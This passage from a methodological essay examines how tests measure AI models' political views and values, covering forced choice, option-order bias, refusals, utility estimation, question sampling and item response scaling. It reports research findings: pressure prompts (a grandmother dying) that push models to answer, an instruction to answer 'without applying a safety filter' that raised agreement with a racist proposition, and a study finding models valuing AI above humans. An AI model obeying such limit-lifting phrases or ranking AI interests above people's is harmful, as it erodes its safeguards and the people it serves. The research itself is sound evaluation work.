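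Similarly, rankings don't show how strongly a respondent holds its values. Suppose Model E rates the importance of honesty, kindness and fairness at 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, and Model F rates them at 3, 2 and 1. Both put honesty first and fairness last. Asking about each pair many times doesn't help if how often a model picks each value depends only on the gap between the ratings, because the gaps are also the same. The models' choices differ only when one of these values conflicts with something outside the list. If both rate following a user's instructions at 5, Model E would refuse an instruction to lie and Model F would obey it.

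### Forced and free answers to the same propositions

Criticism of forced choice in tests of AI models goes back largely to Röttger and colleagues. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass test, and 10 of these used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four answers. They then gave ten models the propositions and answer options without telling them to choose. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral, didn't pick an option for about a quarter of the propositions.

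In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 presented arguments for both sides, and only 6 refused outright to answer. Röttger and colleagues doubt that pressing a model to pick a side reveals its political views if it wouldn't otherwise pick one.

The kind of pressure also affected whether models answered. Some prompts only told the model to choose, while others added that the user would lose their job, or that their grandmother would die, if it didn't. When the prompt included such a consequence, the GPT-3.5 models answered at least 80.6 per cent of the time, but the GPT-4 models almost never did. The Llama 2 models answered when the prompt only told them to choose, but stopped when it mentioned bad consequences. The same forcing prompt can therefore produce a different set of answered questions for each model.

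In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the list of options and asked for texts such as blog posts instead. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. The prompts still told the models to take a clear stance, so this experiment doesn't compare forced answers with unforced ones.

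All 42 changes went in one direction, which suggests that the format affected the models' readiness to agree more than their politics. Röttger and colleagues report that the models generally gave more right-leaning and libertarian answers in free text. Their percentages imply that 4 of GPT-3.5's 6 changes on economic propositions and 7 of Mistral's 10 were towards the right, which is weak evidence of an economic shift. The evidence of a shift on the social axis is a little stronger for GPT-3.5, because 11 of its 13 changes there were in the libertarian direction.

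The result can also change when a model gives reasons before giving a number. Libovický used the average squared difference described earlier to compare a Mistral model's answers with those of the American public. The model gave either a number alone or reasons followed by a number. It either chose the most probable next word every time or sampled words at random.

| Answer | Most probable words | Sampled words |
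|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasons, then number | 0.188 | 0.022 |

For comparison, the German and Iranian publics differ by 0.069. Depending on the procedure, the same model is either much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians, or about as close to Americans as one Western public is to another. Reasoning made the model look more American in one column and less American in the other, so a researcher can't treat it as a correction that always shifts the result in the same direction.

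### One questionnaire under 300 sets of conditions

Röttger and colleagues changed one condition at a time on models that are now old. In the 2026 study that reconstructed the Political Compass's scoring, Debevc and colleagues varied many conditions together for eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They drew 300 combinations of language (from 14), instructions, option order, answer labels and other features, and put all 62 propositions to each model under each combination. They then split the variance of a model's score into two parts:

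total variance = average variance within a combination + variance between the combinations' average scores

The first part arises because a model spreads its probability over several answers, and the second because its average answer changes with the conditions. Lowering the temperature shrinks the first part, but in the larger models the second part grew, so the total stayed roughly the same.

Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 52 per cent and "disagree" 48 per cent when the answer options are labelled with letters, and the reverse when they are labelled with digits. If its answers are sampled with ordinary randomness, the average barely depends on the labels. At a temperature of zero, it always answers "agree" with letter labels and "disagree" with digit labels. A researcher who uses only letters will see the same answer in every run and may mistake a near-tie for a firm opinion.

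Language was among the largest influences, often moving scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Instructions and option order also had detectable effects on both axes in every model except the smallest. Debevc and colleagues tested each model under 5,400 sets of conditions, including assigned political roles and different levels of numerical precision, so even a tiny effect would be detectable.

The study also shows that an average score hides how strong individual answers are. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 79 per cent of the economic items, yet its answers pointed left exactly half the time. Its average was near the centre because strong answers in opposite directions cancelled out, and its answers showed no sign of following the propositions' content. Gemma 3 27B's economic answers pointed left 71 per cent of the time. When told to answer as a centrist,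 it cut its use of the two strong options from 61 to 21 per cent, but 64 per cent of its answers still pointed left. Much of its centrism therefore came from choosing "agree" instead of "strongly agree".

In a smaller English-only comparison, models wrote a free answer before choosing an option. Qwen models in reasoning mode scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian when they wrote first than when they chose directly. Without that mode, the shifts were 0.65 and 0.72 points, small enough that chance could explain them. The comparison has only 12 matching sets of conditions per model, so the sizes of the shifts are uncertain. Still, the economic shift is in the opposite direction to the one Röttger and colleagues reported, so it is unlikely that free text just reveals a more right-wing position that a list of options had hidden.

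An instruction meant to make a model answer can also change what it answers. One of the introductions told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the free-answer format, this raised average agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by 1.32 steps on the four-step scale. If a model has learned to challenge such a premise, the answer it gives under this instruction isn't its usual one.

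### What reversing the options reveals

Models can favour an option because of its position or its label, such as the letter A. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 43 models in which a preference for "A" persisted after the researchers randomised the order of the options. Randomising only spreads the benefit of this preference evenly over the options. Debevc and colleagues therefore reversed the order of the answers, the order of the labels, both or neither, and averaged the four results.

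Averaging over both orders of the options keeps a preference for the first or second option from looking like a political view, but it can make that preference look like indifference. A model that always picks the first option scores 50 per cent when each option comes first half the time. So does a model that picks at random, and so does one with firm preferences that happen to be evenly split. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that Claude Opus came out almost perfectly even on eight questions of taste, such as which café name is better. The score alone couldn't show whether the model was indifferent or was choosing by position.

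Researchers can learn more by asking every question with the options in both orders and counting how often the model repeats its choice. A model with a firm preference picks the same option both times, one that answers at random does so about half the time, and one that always picks the first option never does. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applied this check to 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term rewards, and classed agreement below 10 per cent as catastrophic. Random choices between two options are very unlikely to produce agreement that low over many questions, so it suggests that the model is choosing by position or label. The bias also depended on the question. In the Claude family, for instance, it peaked when the long-term reward was 20 to 50 years away.

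A model that reverses its choice when the options are reordered may be ignoring their content altogether, or it may use position only to choose between options it rates about equally. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) distinguishes these possibilities by showing a model each option alone, so that order can't affect its assessment, and then showing it the full list. Order mostly affected which of its few top-ranked options the model then chose. Similarly, in the example above, the order of the list changes the score a great deal because of the 80 ties, even though the model has genuine preferences in the other 20 pairs.

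For many recent models, the average effect of order is small. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) initially asked each model every question 33 times, with the options in one order for some runs and in the other order for the rest. Listing an option first raised its share of the answers by an average of 2.1 percentage points, and in 82.7 per cent of cases a model gave the same answer all 33 times. But small averages can hide large effects that depend on the format. In follow-up questions, GPT-5 mini moved 15.8 points towards the first option when it restated its view in its own words, and 23.3 points towards the last when it had to say yes or no. Subtracting a fixed amount for being listed first would therefore not correct both results.

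### Refusals and middle options

A researcher can let the model decline to answer and count that as a response. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) put 105 statements on American economic and social issues to GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and liberal and conservative versions of both that they had trained. The models answered in their own words, and another model sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

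| Version | GPT-3.5: no stance | Llama 3.2 1B: no stance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 55.0% |
| Trained to be liberal | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained to be conservative | 1.7% | 12.6% |

Wachter and colleagues analysed these replies in two stages, both with item response models like those that political scientists fit to votes. The first stage estimates the probability that a model takes no stance on a statement:

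P(no stance) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *θ* is the model's general tendency to avoid taking a stance, *α* is the statement's discrimination, and *β* is the value of *θ* at which a model takes no stance half the time. With *α* = 1, a model whose *θ* is 2.5 above *β* takes no stance 92 per cent of the time, which is about the rate for GPT-3.5.

The second stage uses only the replies that take a stance, and estimates a separate left-right position from them. It gives each step between adjacent answers its own threshold, so the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" can vary between statements. This keeps some of the information about how strongly a view is held, which a choice between two options loses.

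Wachter and colleagues conclude that models like GPT-3.5 mostly avoid taking sides, and so are much less ideologically biased than earlier studies had claimed. That conclusion is reasonable for users who ask the model for its opinion, but it applies less to users who ask for an essay on one side of an issue, or to programs that need a yes or a no.

The second stage also has a selection problem. GPT-3.5 gave 105 replies to each of 105 statements, or about 11,000 in total, but took a stance in only about 820. If it took a stance mainly on statements that most people accept, its estimated position would reveal little about its views on contested ones. The legislator model mentioned earlier addresses this by estimating the decision to vote and the choice of side together, whereas Wachter and colleagues estimate the two separately.

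A middle answer can mean many things, so adding a neutral option is a less simple remedy than it looks. Wachter and colleagues review survey research in which people chose the middle answer because they held a moderate view, hadn't decided, didn't know enough, found the question unclear, thought the answer depended on the situation or didn't want to reveal their opinion. The usual scoring treats all of these as the same position. On a scale from −2 (most left-wing) to 2 (most right-wing), a model that picks the middle on 80 questions and the most right-wing answer on 20 averages 0.4. This makes it look mildly right-wing, although it may have strong views on a fifth of the questions and none on the rest.

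The survey research that Wachter and colleagues cite also found that a middle option makes answers more valid on topics where many people really are neutral, and less valid on polarising ones. Most political tests of AI models cover polarising topics, so the researchers let models decline to answer but gave them no middle option.

Whether a model declines to answer depends partly on how hard the researcher presses it. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), Mistral declined to decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. But when the researcher pressed the models to decide whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife, all eight, including Mistral, said the theft was justified. It is hard to know how many would have said so without being pressed.

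Models don't always give neutral answers when they are allowed to, either. Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, asked models about major social questions with substantial arguments on both sides. The models rarely claimed to be neutral, unlike some of those in Mahajan and colleagues' study, and their answers were often incoherent. A low rate of neutral answers is therefore poor evidence that a model has settled views, and this incoherence is a reason to ask related questions before concluding that it does.

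### Utilities estimated from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) treat a model's forced-choice answers as evidence of a system of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and one in which AI systems gain the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, asked each model which state it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They showed the pairs in both orders and pooled the answers.

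From the pooled choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how much the model values it. Their method assumes that the utility of outcome *x* varies from one choice to the next around a mean *μ*ₓ with variance *σ*ₓ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Mazeika and colleagues call a model's preferences coherent if this formula predicts its choices well. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Cycles were rarer in larger models, and in the largest they occurred in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. If every preference were a coin toss, a quarter of these sets would form a cycle, so the largest models' choices are far from random. Larger models were also more decisive and more consistent across different presentations of the same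 pair.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and that some of the values are disturbing. They report that models value AI systems above humans in some cases. They reject the objection that models merely repeat opinions from their training data, arguing that a haphazard collection of opinions wouldn't fit a single scale as well as the models' preferences do.

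The lack of cycles is good evidence that the choices follow an order, but weaker evidence that the order reflects values. Any consistent rule avoids cycles, including always choosing the outcome with the more cheerful description. The utilities are also purely relative, since adding 100 to every *μ* changes no predicted choice. They therefore can't show whether a model regards an outcome as good or just less bad than the others. Like Models E and F, two models could have identical utilities but differ greatly in what they would give up for any outcome on the list.

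Pooling the two orders is sensible, but it makes a 50 per cent result ambiguous. It can mean that the model is indifferent, that it prefers a position, or that it has no way of ranking the two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues mention this last possibility, a "preferential gap", when they set out the theory. *The Hardness of the Practical Might* (2024) sets out the small-improvement argument, which philosophers use to distinguish a gap from indifference. Suppose someone prefers neither a career in law nor one in music to the other. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in law should make them prefer law. If it doesn't, even though they would certainly take the better-paid law job over the original one, they aren't indifferent between law and music.

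A good fit to the utility model can't rule out this pattern. For example, the two law jobs could have mean utilities of 0 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.05, while music has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 2. The formula then predicts that the better-paid law job beats the other in 92 per cent of choices but beats music in only 51 per cent. The formula reproduces this gap by treating the value of music as highly variable. A reader who sees only the means would place music between the two law jobs.

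*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) forced models to choose between every pair of items in four collections, covering city populations, radioactive half-lives, jokes and whom to sacrifice in a moral dilemma. After controlling for order, wording and labels, it still found that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. A model might, for example, rank people by age in some choices and by number of dependants in others. This fits with Trhlik and colleagues' finding that the rate at which a model trades one outcome for another depends on what it is writing.

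The two sets of results are compatible, because one ranking can predict most choices while several predict more. But they limit what we can conclude from a single utility scale. Mazeika and colleagues provide strong evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently under this prompt, but much weaker evidence about how much a model values something or what it would do if it could also ask for more information or decline. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reuses the prompt in a potentially stricter test of the rankings, comparing graded versions of an outcome with a fixed alternative, both with and without reasoning. If each step makes the outcome better, a model with one stable utility scale should switch from the alternative to the outcome at most once, apart from random error.

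### Whether ratings predict choices

If a forced choice reflects what a model values, the model should tend to pick the option it rated higher when it saw each one alone. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,144 situations from four collections, including the AI dilemmas of Chiu and colleagues and the everyday messages of Han and colleagues. Each model rated every possible response separately, chose between responses shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer. The study covered 35 models, 15 of them base models that hadn't been trained as assistants.

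A pair scored 1 if the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other and 0.5 if it had rated them equally. The final figure is the average score minus 0.5, so it is zero when ratings don't predict choices. Only 17 models gave enough usable answers to calculate it. It was positive for all 17 in all four collections, with a median of 0.228, and for ten models the result also passed the study's stricter checks.

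Ties affect this number too. A median of 0.228 means that the average score was about 0.73. With no ties, this would mean that the model chose the higher-rated response in 73 per cent of pairs. If it had rated 40 per cent of pairs equally, the same median would mean that it chose the higher-rated response in 88 per cent of the remaining pairs (0.228 / 0.6 + 0.5). The ratings clearly help predict choices, but how reliably they do so depends on how often the model rated both responses the same.

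Reversing the options changed the choices of all 18 models with enough data for that test. Ten leaned towards the first option, by up to 15.7 percentage points, and eight towards the second, by up to 11.4. The median lean was only 2.2 points towards the first, partly because the opposite leanings cancel.

The order of the options matters less when a preference is strong. Chetvergov and colleagues had models choose between their own earlier answer and one the researchers supplied. They scored a choice as 1 if the model picked its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picked the other answer in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median score for the 17 eligible models was 0.79, so the typical model picked its own answer in both orders at least 79 per cent of the time. It isn't clear that this preference has much to do with values, as a model may simply favour text in its own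 style.

The values models expressed in their ratings were closer to those in their choices than to those in their free answers. The researchers used a program to infer how strongly each kind of answer expressed ten basic values. The median correlation between the resulting value rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, but only 0.43 for ratings and free answers. Some of the drop may come from the program, which found no values in almost half of the free answers. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a reply that offered support and financial advice, but chose a different reply in all eight comparisons that included it. The reply it wrote itself focused on legal options and safety.

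### The case for forced choice

Despite these problems, forced choice has two advantages over ratings. It exposes trade-offs between values, which ratings can hide because a respondent can rate every value as very important. It also makes respondents easier to compare when they must all use the same answers in the same proportions, because none can use the top of the scale more freely than others.

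A Q-sort takes this idea furthest by having respondents sort a set of statements into columns from least to most important, with a fixed number of places in each column. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), Zheng, Ren and colleagues gave 140 moral statements to 35 people and 12 models. Each sort had 8 statements in the top column (+4), 8 in the bottom column (−4) and 28 in the middle, with fixed numbers in the columns between. The people sorted the statements directly, while the models ranked all 140 and a program assigned them to columns by rank.

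The fixed columns remove the effect of the tendency to agree that Meyer and colleagues found in personality questionnaires. If a model's rating of each statement is its true importance plus a constant *b*, then the difference between two ratings is (*θ*₁ + *b*) − (*θ*₂ + *b*) = *θ*₁ − *θ*₂, so *b* doesn't affect the ranking. But the columns also force every respondent's scores to have an average of zero and the same spread, so someone who cares deeply about all 140 principles can produce the same sort as someone who cares about none.

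A model's forced rankings can also be repeatable without resembling how people organise the statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated sorts correlated at 0.997, but its similarity to the human pattern was only 0.065, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.1 came closest to the human pattern, though at only 0.37, and its repeated sorts correlated at just 0.47. A model that copied out the statements in the order it received them would also be perfectly repeatable, as long as the list stayed the same.

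A fixed distribution doesn't protect the results from wording either. When Zheng and colleagues rephrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, the model's average rankings under the different wordings had a correlation of 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at a higher temperature. They had only three runs per wording, but random variation between runs can't easily explain correlations this low. Given how well the model's repeated sorts agreed, averages of three runs should correlate at about 0.73 if the wording made no difference. Forcing everyone to sort answers into the same columns can make the results seem more comparable than they are.

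Forced choice is easiest to defend when the model will face forced choices in use. If a program must approve or reject each application, a researcher who wants to predict its decisions should test the model with the same two options. The estimate should then include even the arbitrary part of the model's answers. If the program always lists option A first, the model with 80 ties will choose A 94 per cent of the time, so the balanced score of 54 per cent would be a poor forecast.

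## How a test can correct for its choice of questions

The bias in the health and policing example disappears if the test contains the two topics in the same proportions as the target population of questions. A designer can achieve this by defining that population and drawing questions from it at random, although it is hard to find a list to draw from. In the error formula *b*² + *σ*² / *n*, random sampling makes *b* zero, leaving only *σ*² / *n*, which shrinks as the test gets longer.

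### Sampling from real requests

Survey researchers call such a list a sampling frame. A researcher comparing a model with legislators can use every vote a parliament held in a given period. A record of what users have asked is the natural frame for describing how a model treats its users.

*IssueBench* (2025) covers requests for help with writing, one of the most popular uses of language models. The researchers extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, which are requests with a gap for the issue, from five datasets of real conversations. They phrased each issue in three ways and put every phrasing into every template, which gave 2,490,576 prompts. They used these to look for "issue bias" in eight models, a consistent tendency to take a particular stance on a particular issue.

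This design takes the issues and the style of the requests from users, but it doesn't reflect how often users raise each issue. Every issue appears in 11,748 prompts, however many users asked about it. This isn't a problem when results are reported separately for each issue, but a single average over all 212 would give a rarely raised issue as much weight as a common one. Some prompts presumably combine an issue and a style of request in a way that nobody would. Although the dataset has 2.5 million prompts, any conclusion about issues that aren't on the list rests on a sample of 212 issues.

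*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) gives a better idea of how common political conversations are. Zu studied 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and counted a message as political if it concerned public power or the business of government. That includes asking how a benefit works or drafting a complaint to an agency. Two AI models applied this definition to the users' messages, and 3.9 per cent of the conversations contained political content. A researcher sampling at random would therefore need about 1,230 conversations to find 48 political ones.

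Users in these conversations asked for information, drafted text and processed documents far more often than they stated opinions, so most of the conversations don't resemble a values test. If a test is meant to measure how a model behaves towards its users, a questionnaire made of contested propositions leaves out most of their political requests, and many of the omitted requests have no left-wing or right-wing answer. A researcher could reasonably measure only requests where a political slant is possible, but should then say so, because the score no longer describes political use in general.

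Public chat logs are also an imperfect frame, because people had to do something unusual to end up in them.

| Collection | How a conversation got in | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | The user agreed to let researchers collect and release it | 3,176,122 |
| LMSYS-Chat | The user visited a site for trying out and comparing models | 991,075 |
| ShareChat | The user made it public through a share link | 129,337 |

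Zu warns that none of these datasets is a probability sample of AI users, voters or citizens. The share of political conversations differs several-fold between platforms, and WildChat supplies 74 per cent of the total, so the overall figure mostly describes WildChat. Someone with a question about an abortion or their immigration status has a good reason not to ask it on a service that publishes conversations. Companies that build a model into their own products don't contribute their traffic either.

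The mix can also change within days. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, US users' political conversations contained more opinions, more emotional language and more extreme positions, a change that a sample from October would have missed. Conversations elsewhere showed no comparable shift.

Sampling questions from logs removes the bias that comes from a test writer's own idea of what matters, but introduces a bias towards the people who appear in the logs. This new bias is probably smaller if the test is meant to measure ordinary use. Sampling from logs does little for someone who wants to know how a model would advise a police department, because such requests may be too rare to show up in a sample.

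### Reweighting the answers

A designer who can't draw a new sample of questions can still change how much each answer counts. If health and policing each get half the weight, the agenda effect disappears, and Model A scores (90 + 30) / 2 = 60 per cent on both of the earlier tests, instead of 75 on one and 45 on the other.

The correction costs some precision. On the test with 30 health items and 10 policing items, each policing answer now counts three times as much as each health answer. If the weights add up to one, a standard formula gives the number of equally weighted items that would be as precise:

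effective number of items = 1 / Σ (weight²)

The effective number of items here is 1 / (30 × (1/60)² + 10 × (1/20)²) = 30, so the 40 items give the same precision as 30 equally weighted ones. With 38 health items and 2 policing items, the effective number would be less than 8, because two answers would determine half the score.

Reweighting cannot correct for an issue that the test never asked about. Suppose the target population is 40 per cent health, 40 per cent policing and 20 per cent housing, and the test has no housing items. If the model scores 90 on health and 30 on policing, those topics contribute 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 48 points. Housing could add from 0 to 20 points, so the correct score is between 48 and 68. Researchers usually drop the missing topic and report 60, which assumes that the model's housing score would equal the average of the other two. Reporting the range would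 be more honest, and it would also show how much uncertainty a few housing questions could remove.

Weighting topics can't correct a lopsided choice of questions within one. If all the policing items concern police budgets and none concern sentencing, giving policing the right share only changes how much the budget items count. A designer can divide the topics more finely, but then each has fewer items and a noisier score.

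Someone also has to choose the weights. Even equal weights depend on how the designer divides up the subject. If the designer splits policing into two topics, police budgets and sentencing, and Model A is 30 per cent left-wing on both, its equally weighted score falls from 60 to 50. Weights based on chat logs have the same problems as the logs.

Publishing the score for every topic, with the number of items behind it, lets readers apply weights that suit their own purpose.

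### Placing models and people on one scale

Sampling and weighting help to describe one respondent. To compare a model with legislators or voters who answered a different set of questions, researchers need common items, which are questions that both the model and the people answered. They use the answers to these items to convert positions on one scale into positions on the other.

Suppose a researcher fits one item response model to legislators' votes and another to AI models' answers. Each scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Three items appear in both datasets, with cutpoints at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on the legislators' scale and at −1, 0.5 and 2 on the AI models' scale. The conversion that lines them up is

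position among legislators = (position among AI models − 0.5) / 3

An AI model at −0.4 on its own scale therefore belongs at −0.3 among the legislators.

Political scientists have used such links to compare people who never vote in the same chamber. Michael Bailey (2007) put American presidents, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices on one scale using cases and bills on which people from more than one institution had taken a position. Without these links, a score of 0.3 for a justice and 0.3 for a senator might not mean the same thing.

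The method assumes that a common item has the same cutpoint for everyone. Clinton argues that this can fail even when the wording is identical, because legislators who vote strategically respond to what they expect to happen after the vote, and this can differ between years or institutions. Jeffrey Lewis and Chris Tausanovitch (2013) found evidence against the assumption for scales that combine American voters with their legislators.

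When only a few items link the two scales, one bad item can noticeably distort the estimate. Suppose the researcher has only the first and third items from the example, and AI models respond unusually to the third, so that its cutpoint on their scale is 0.5 instead of 2. The conversion that fits these two items then places the AI model at −0.1 on the legislators' scale instead of −0.3.

Psychometricians say that an item shows differential item functioning if people from two groups answer it differently despite having the same position on the scale. There are good reasons to expect this between people and AI models. Several Political Compass propositions concern the respondent's country, which a model doesn't have. A voter who says taxes are too high means this year's taxes where she lives, whereas a model may be answering about taxes in general. A tendency to agree with everything, which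 Meyer and colleagues found in models' answers to personality questionnaires, also affects items differently depending on whether agreeing counts as left-wing.

To check an item, a researcher first estimates everyone's position from other items that seem safe, then compares people and models at the same position. Suppose that, among those who give the left-wing answer to 60 per cent of the safe items, 55 per cent of voters and 95 per cent of models give the left-wing answer to a question about public broadcasting. The researcher should stop using that question as a link, but can keep it in the test with a separate cutpoint for each group, because it may still separate one model from another.

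This check finds items that stand out from the rest. It can't find a distortion that affects all of them. Under the model from the section on legislators, the probability of the right-wing answer is Φ(*βx* − *α*). If every cutpoint is lower for AI models by the same distance *d*, the probability becomes

Φ(*β*(*x* + *d*) − *α*)

If every common item is slightly easier for models to agree with for reasons unrelated to politics, the statistics will show a political difference. A model at *x* will give the same answers as an unaffected respondent at *x* + *d*, where *d* is the size of the shift. Party pressure on legislators causes the same ambiguity.

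Wachter and colleagues note that item response models can detect differential item functioning, for instance between families of language models. Their own test wouldn't support a comparison with people, because they estimated the properties of its items from only six AI models. Asking the same model 105 times shows how much its answers vary, but very little about how an item works for respondents in general.

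*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* shows what a larger version could look like, though for tests with correct answers. Land and Bikel (2026) gave 20,986 items to 114 models, chosen so that no two models had nearly the same pattern of right and wrong answers. They estimated each model's overall ability, then looked for subsets of items on which it did better or worse than that ability predicted. Models built to grade other models' outputs did relatively well on items about which of two answers people prefer and relatively badly on mathematics. The differences from predicted performance were modest, typically 0.2 to 0.5 of the standard deviation between models.

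The same procedure would work for a values test, with issues in place of subjects. It would show, for example, whether all of one company's models are further right on policing than their overall positions suggest. Land and Bikel also flagged items that stronger models got wrong more often than weaker ones, and 95 per cent of their 200 most suspicious items had a faulty answer key. A values test could similarly flag items scored as right-wing that left-leaning models endorse more often than right-leaning ones.

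*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) includes people's survey answers in the prompt as examples. This made models' scores more stable, which makes them easier to compare. It doesn't establish that an item works the same way for models and people, and the score now describes a model that has just read other people's answers. The researcher also has to justify the choice of which answers to include.

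### Counting the questions as a source of uncertainty

Even random samples of questions give slightly different scores from one another. Researchers often report only the variation between repeated runs of the same questions, which leaves out the variation between samples.

Suppose that answers run from −2 to 2. A model's average position varies between issues with a standard deviation of 0.4, and its answers to single items vary around the average for the issue with a standard deviation of 0.8. For a test with 8 issues and 6 items on each, the standard error of the score is

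√(0.4² / 8 + 0.8² / 48) = √(0.16 / 8 + 0.64 / 48) ≈ 0.18

The first term depends only on the number of issues, so adding items on the same issues soon stops helping.

| Issues | Items per issue | Total items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 12 | 96 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 3 | 48 | 0.15 |
| 48 | 1 | 48 | 0.13 |

Spreading the original 48 items over twice as many issues reduces the standard error more than doubling the length of the test does. With only 8 issues, the standard error can't fall below 0.14, however many items the designer writes. A researcher who treats the 48 answers in the first row as independent would report a standard error of about 0.13, which is correct only for the last row.

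One item per issue gives the smallest error for the overall score, but it makes the scores for single issues nearly useless. Three or four items on each of many issues is probably a sensible compromise. The formula assumes that the designer drew the issues at random. If someone picked them by hand, it roughly estimates the random error but doesn't measure the bias.

The difference between two models' scores is often more certain than either score. If both models answer the same questions, an issue on which every model leans left raises both scores, and the shared effect cancels in the subtraction. In the example, suppose that three quarters of the variance between issues, and the same share of the variance between items, is common to all models. The standard error of the difference between two models is then 0.13 for the first design, compared with 0.26 if each model answered its own random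 set of questions.

Generalizability theory extends this accounting to everything that a researcher could reasonably have done differently. It splits the variation in scores into parts due to the respondents, the questions, the wordings, the runs and the combinations of these, then predicts how precise another design would be. For a values test, leaving out some smaller terms, the error that affects comparisons between models is

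*σ*²(model × issue) / issues + *σ*²(model × item) / items + *σ*²(model × wording) / wordings

The error in a model's level also includes the shifts that all models share, such as a wording that moves everyone to the right.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the method with simulated data in which three AI models grade 120 short texts by language learners. Each model graded every text five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. Repeated gradings by the same model with the same wording agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But when other models and wordings were counted as possible sources of error, the reliability of a single grading was only 0.74. Grading five times with one model and one wording raised it to 0.78. Grading once with each combination of two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88 and took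 only four gradings.

The same arithmetic applies to a values test, although the numbers here are artificial and the AI models in a values test are the respondents instead of the graders. Running the same propositions repeatedly is therefore a poor way to make a score more reliable.

Whether the choice of questions is a source of error depends on the conclusion being drawn. Kishore distinguishes random conditions, which stand for others like them, from fixed conditions, which are the only ones of interest. The Political Compass propositions are fixed for a developer who only compares a model's answers before and after an update, but not for a journalist who concludes from the answers that the model is left-wing.

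The theory deals only with error that varies from one condition to the next. In Kishore's simulation, all the AI graders gave extra credit to longer texts, and this shared bias made the results look more reliable. Similarly, a set of issues all taken from one party's programme could give very consistent scores.

Tests with free-text answers have another source of error, the AI judge that scores them. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that AI judges had given to AI systems and found that adding questions can't compensate for having only one judge. As the number of items grows, reliability approaches

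*σ*²(system) / (*σ*²(system) + *σ*²(system × judge))

The last term represents a judge's preference for some systems. If the variance between systems is 0.04 and this term is 0.01, reliability can't exceed 0.8 with one judge, but a second judge raises the limit to 0.89. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of open-ended prompts, the limit with one judge was 0.60 when Anand allowed for nine possible judges, and just under 0.80 for six current ones. It rose to 0.99 when judges compared two answers side by side, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

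Anand also built a test from the prompts on which systems' scores differed most. With 30 prompts and one judge, its reliability was 0.70, compared with 0.46 for MT-Bench. A designer can therefore make a test more reliable by choosing questions that separate systems, without making it any more representative of the target population.

Researchers who don't want to estimate all these components can get much of the benefit by scoring the model repeatedly on random subsets of the questions. They should draw whole issues, because items on one issue tend to give similar results. Using half the issues each time is convenient because, when every issue has the same weight, the standard deviation of the half-test scores is about equal to the standard error of the full test. In the example with 8 issues there are only 70 possible halves, so a researcher can score them all.

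Comparing scores across subsets of the issues can also show that a ranking depends on a single issue. Suppose Model C is 0.6 points to the right of Model D on climate and 0.05 points to its left on each of seven other issues. Averaged over all eight issues, C is about 0.03 points further right. But of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight issues, C is further right only in the 35 that include climate. A researcher who reports that the order reverses in half of the subsets gives readers a much better idea of the result than one who reports only the two scores to two decimal places.

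This costs nothing, since the model has already given all the answers, but it can't make up for issues missing from the pool.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose their questions

Both companies publish results from their own tests of political bias. The tests measure whether a model treats political requests fairly, rather than where it falls on a left–right scale. The results still depend on which requests each company chose.

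Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the method, the designers began with 60 broad categories prominent in American politics, such as abortion and police reform, and divided them into 150 topics. They combined the topics with nine types of task, including arguing for a position, evaluating evidence and telling a funny story.

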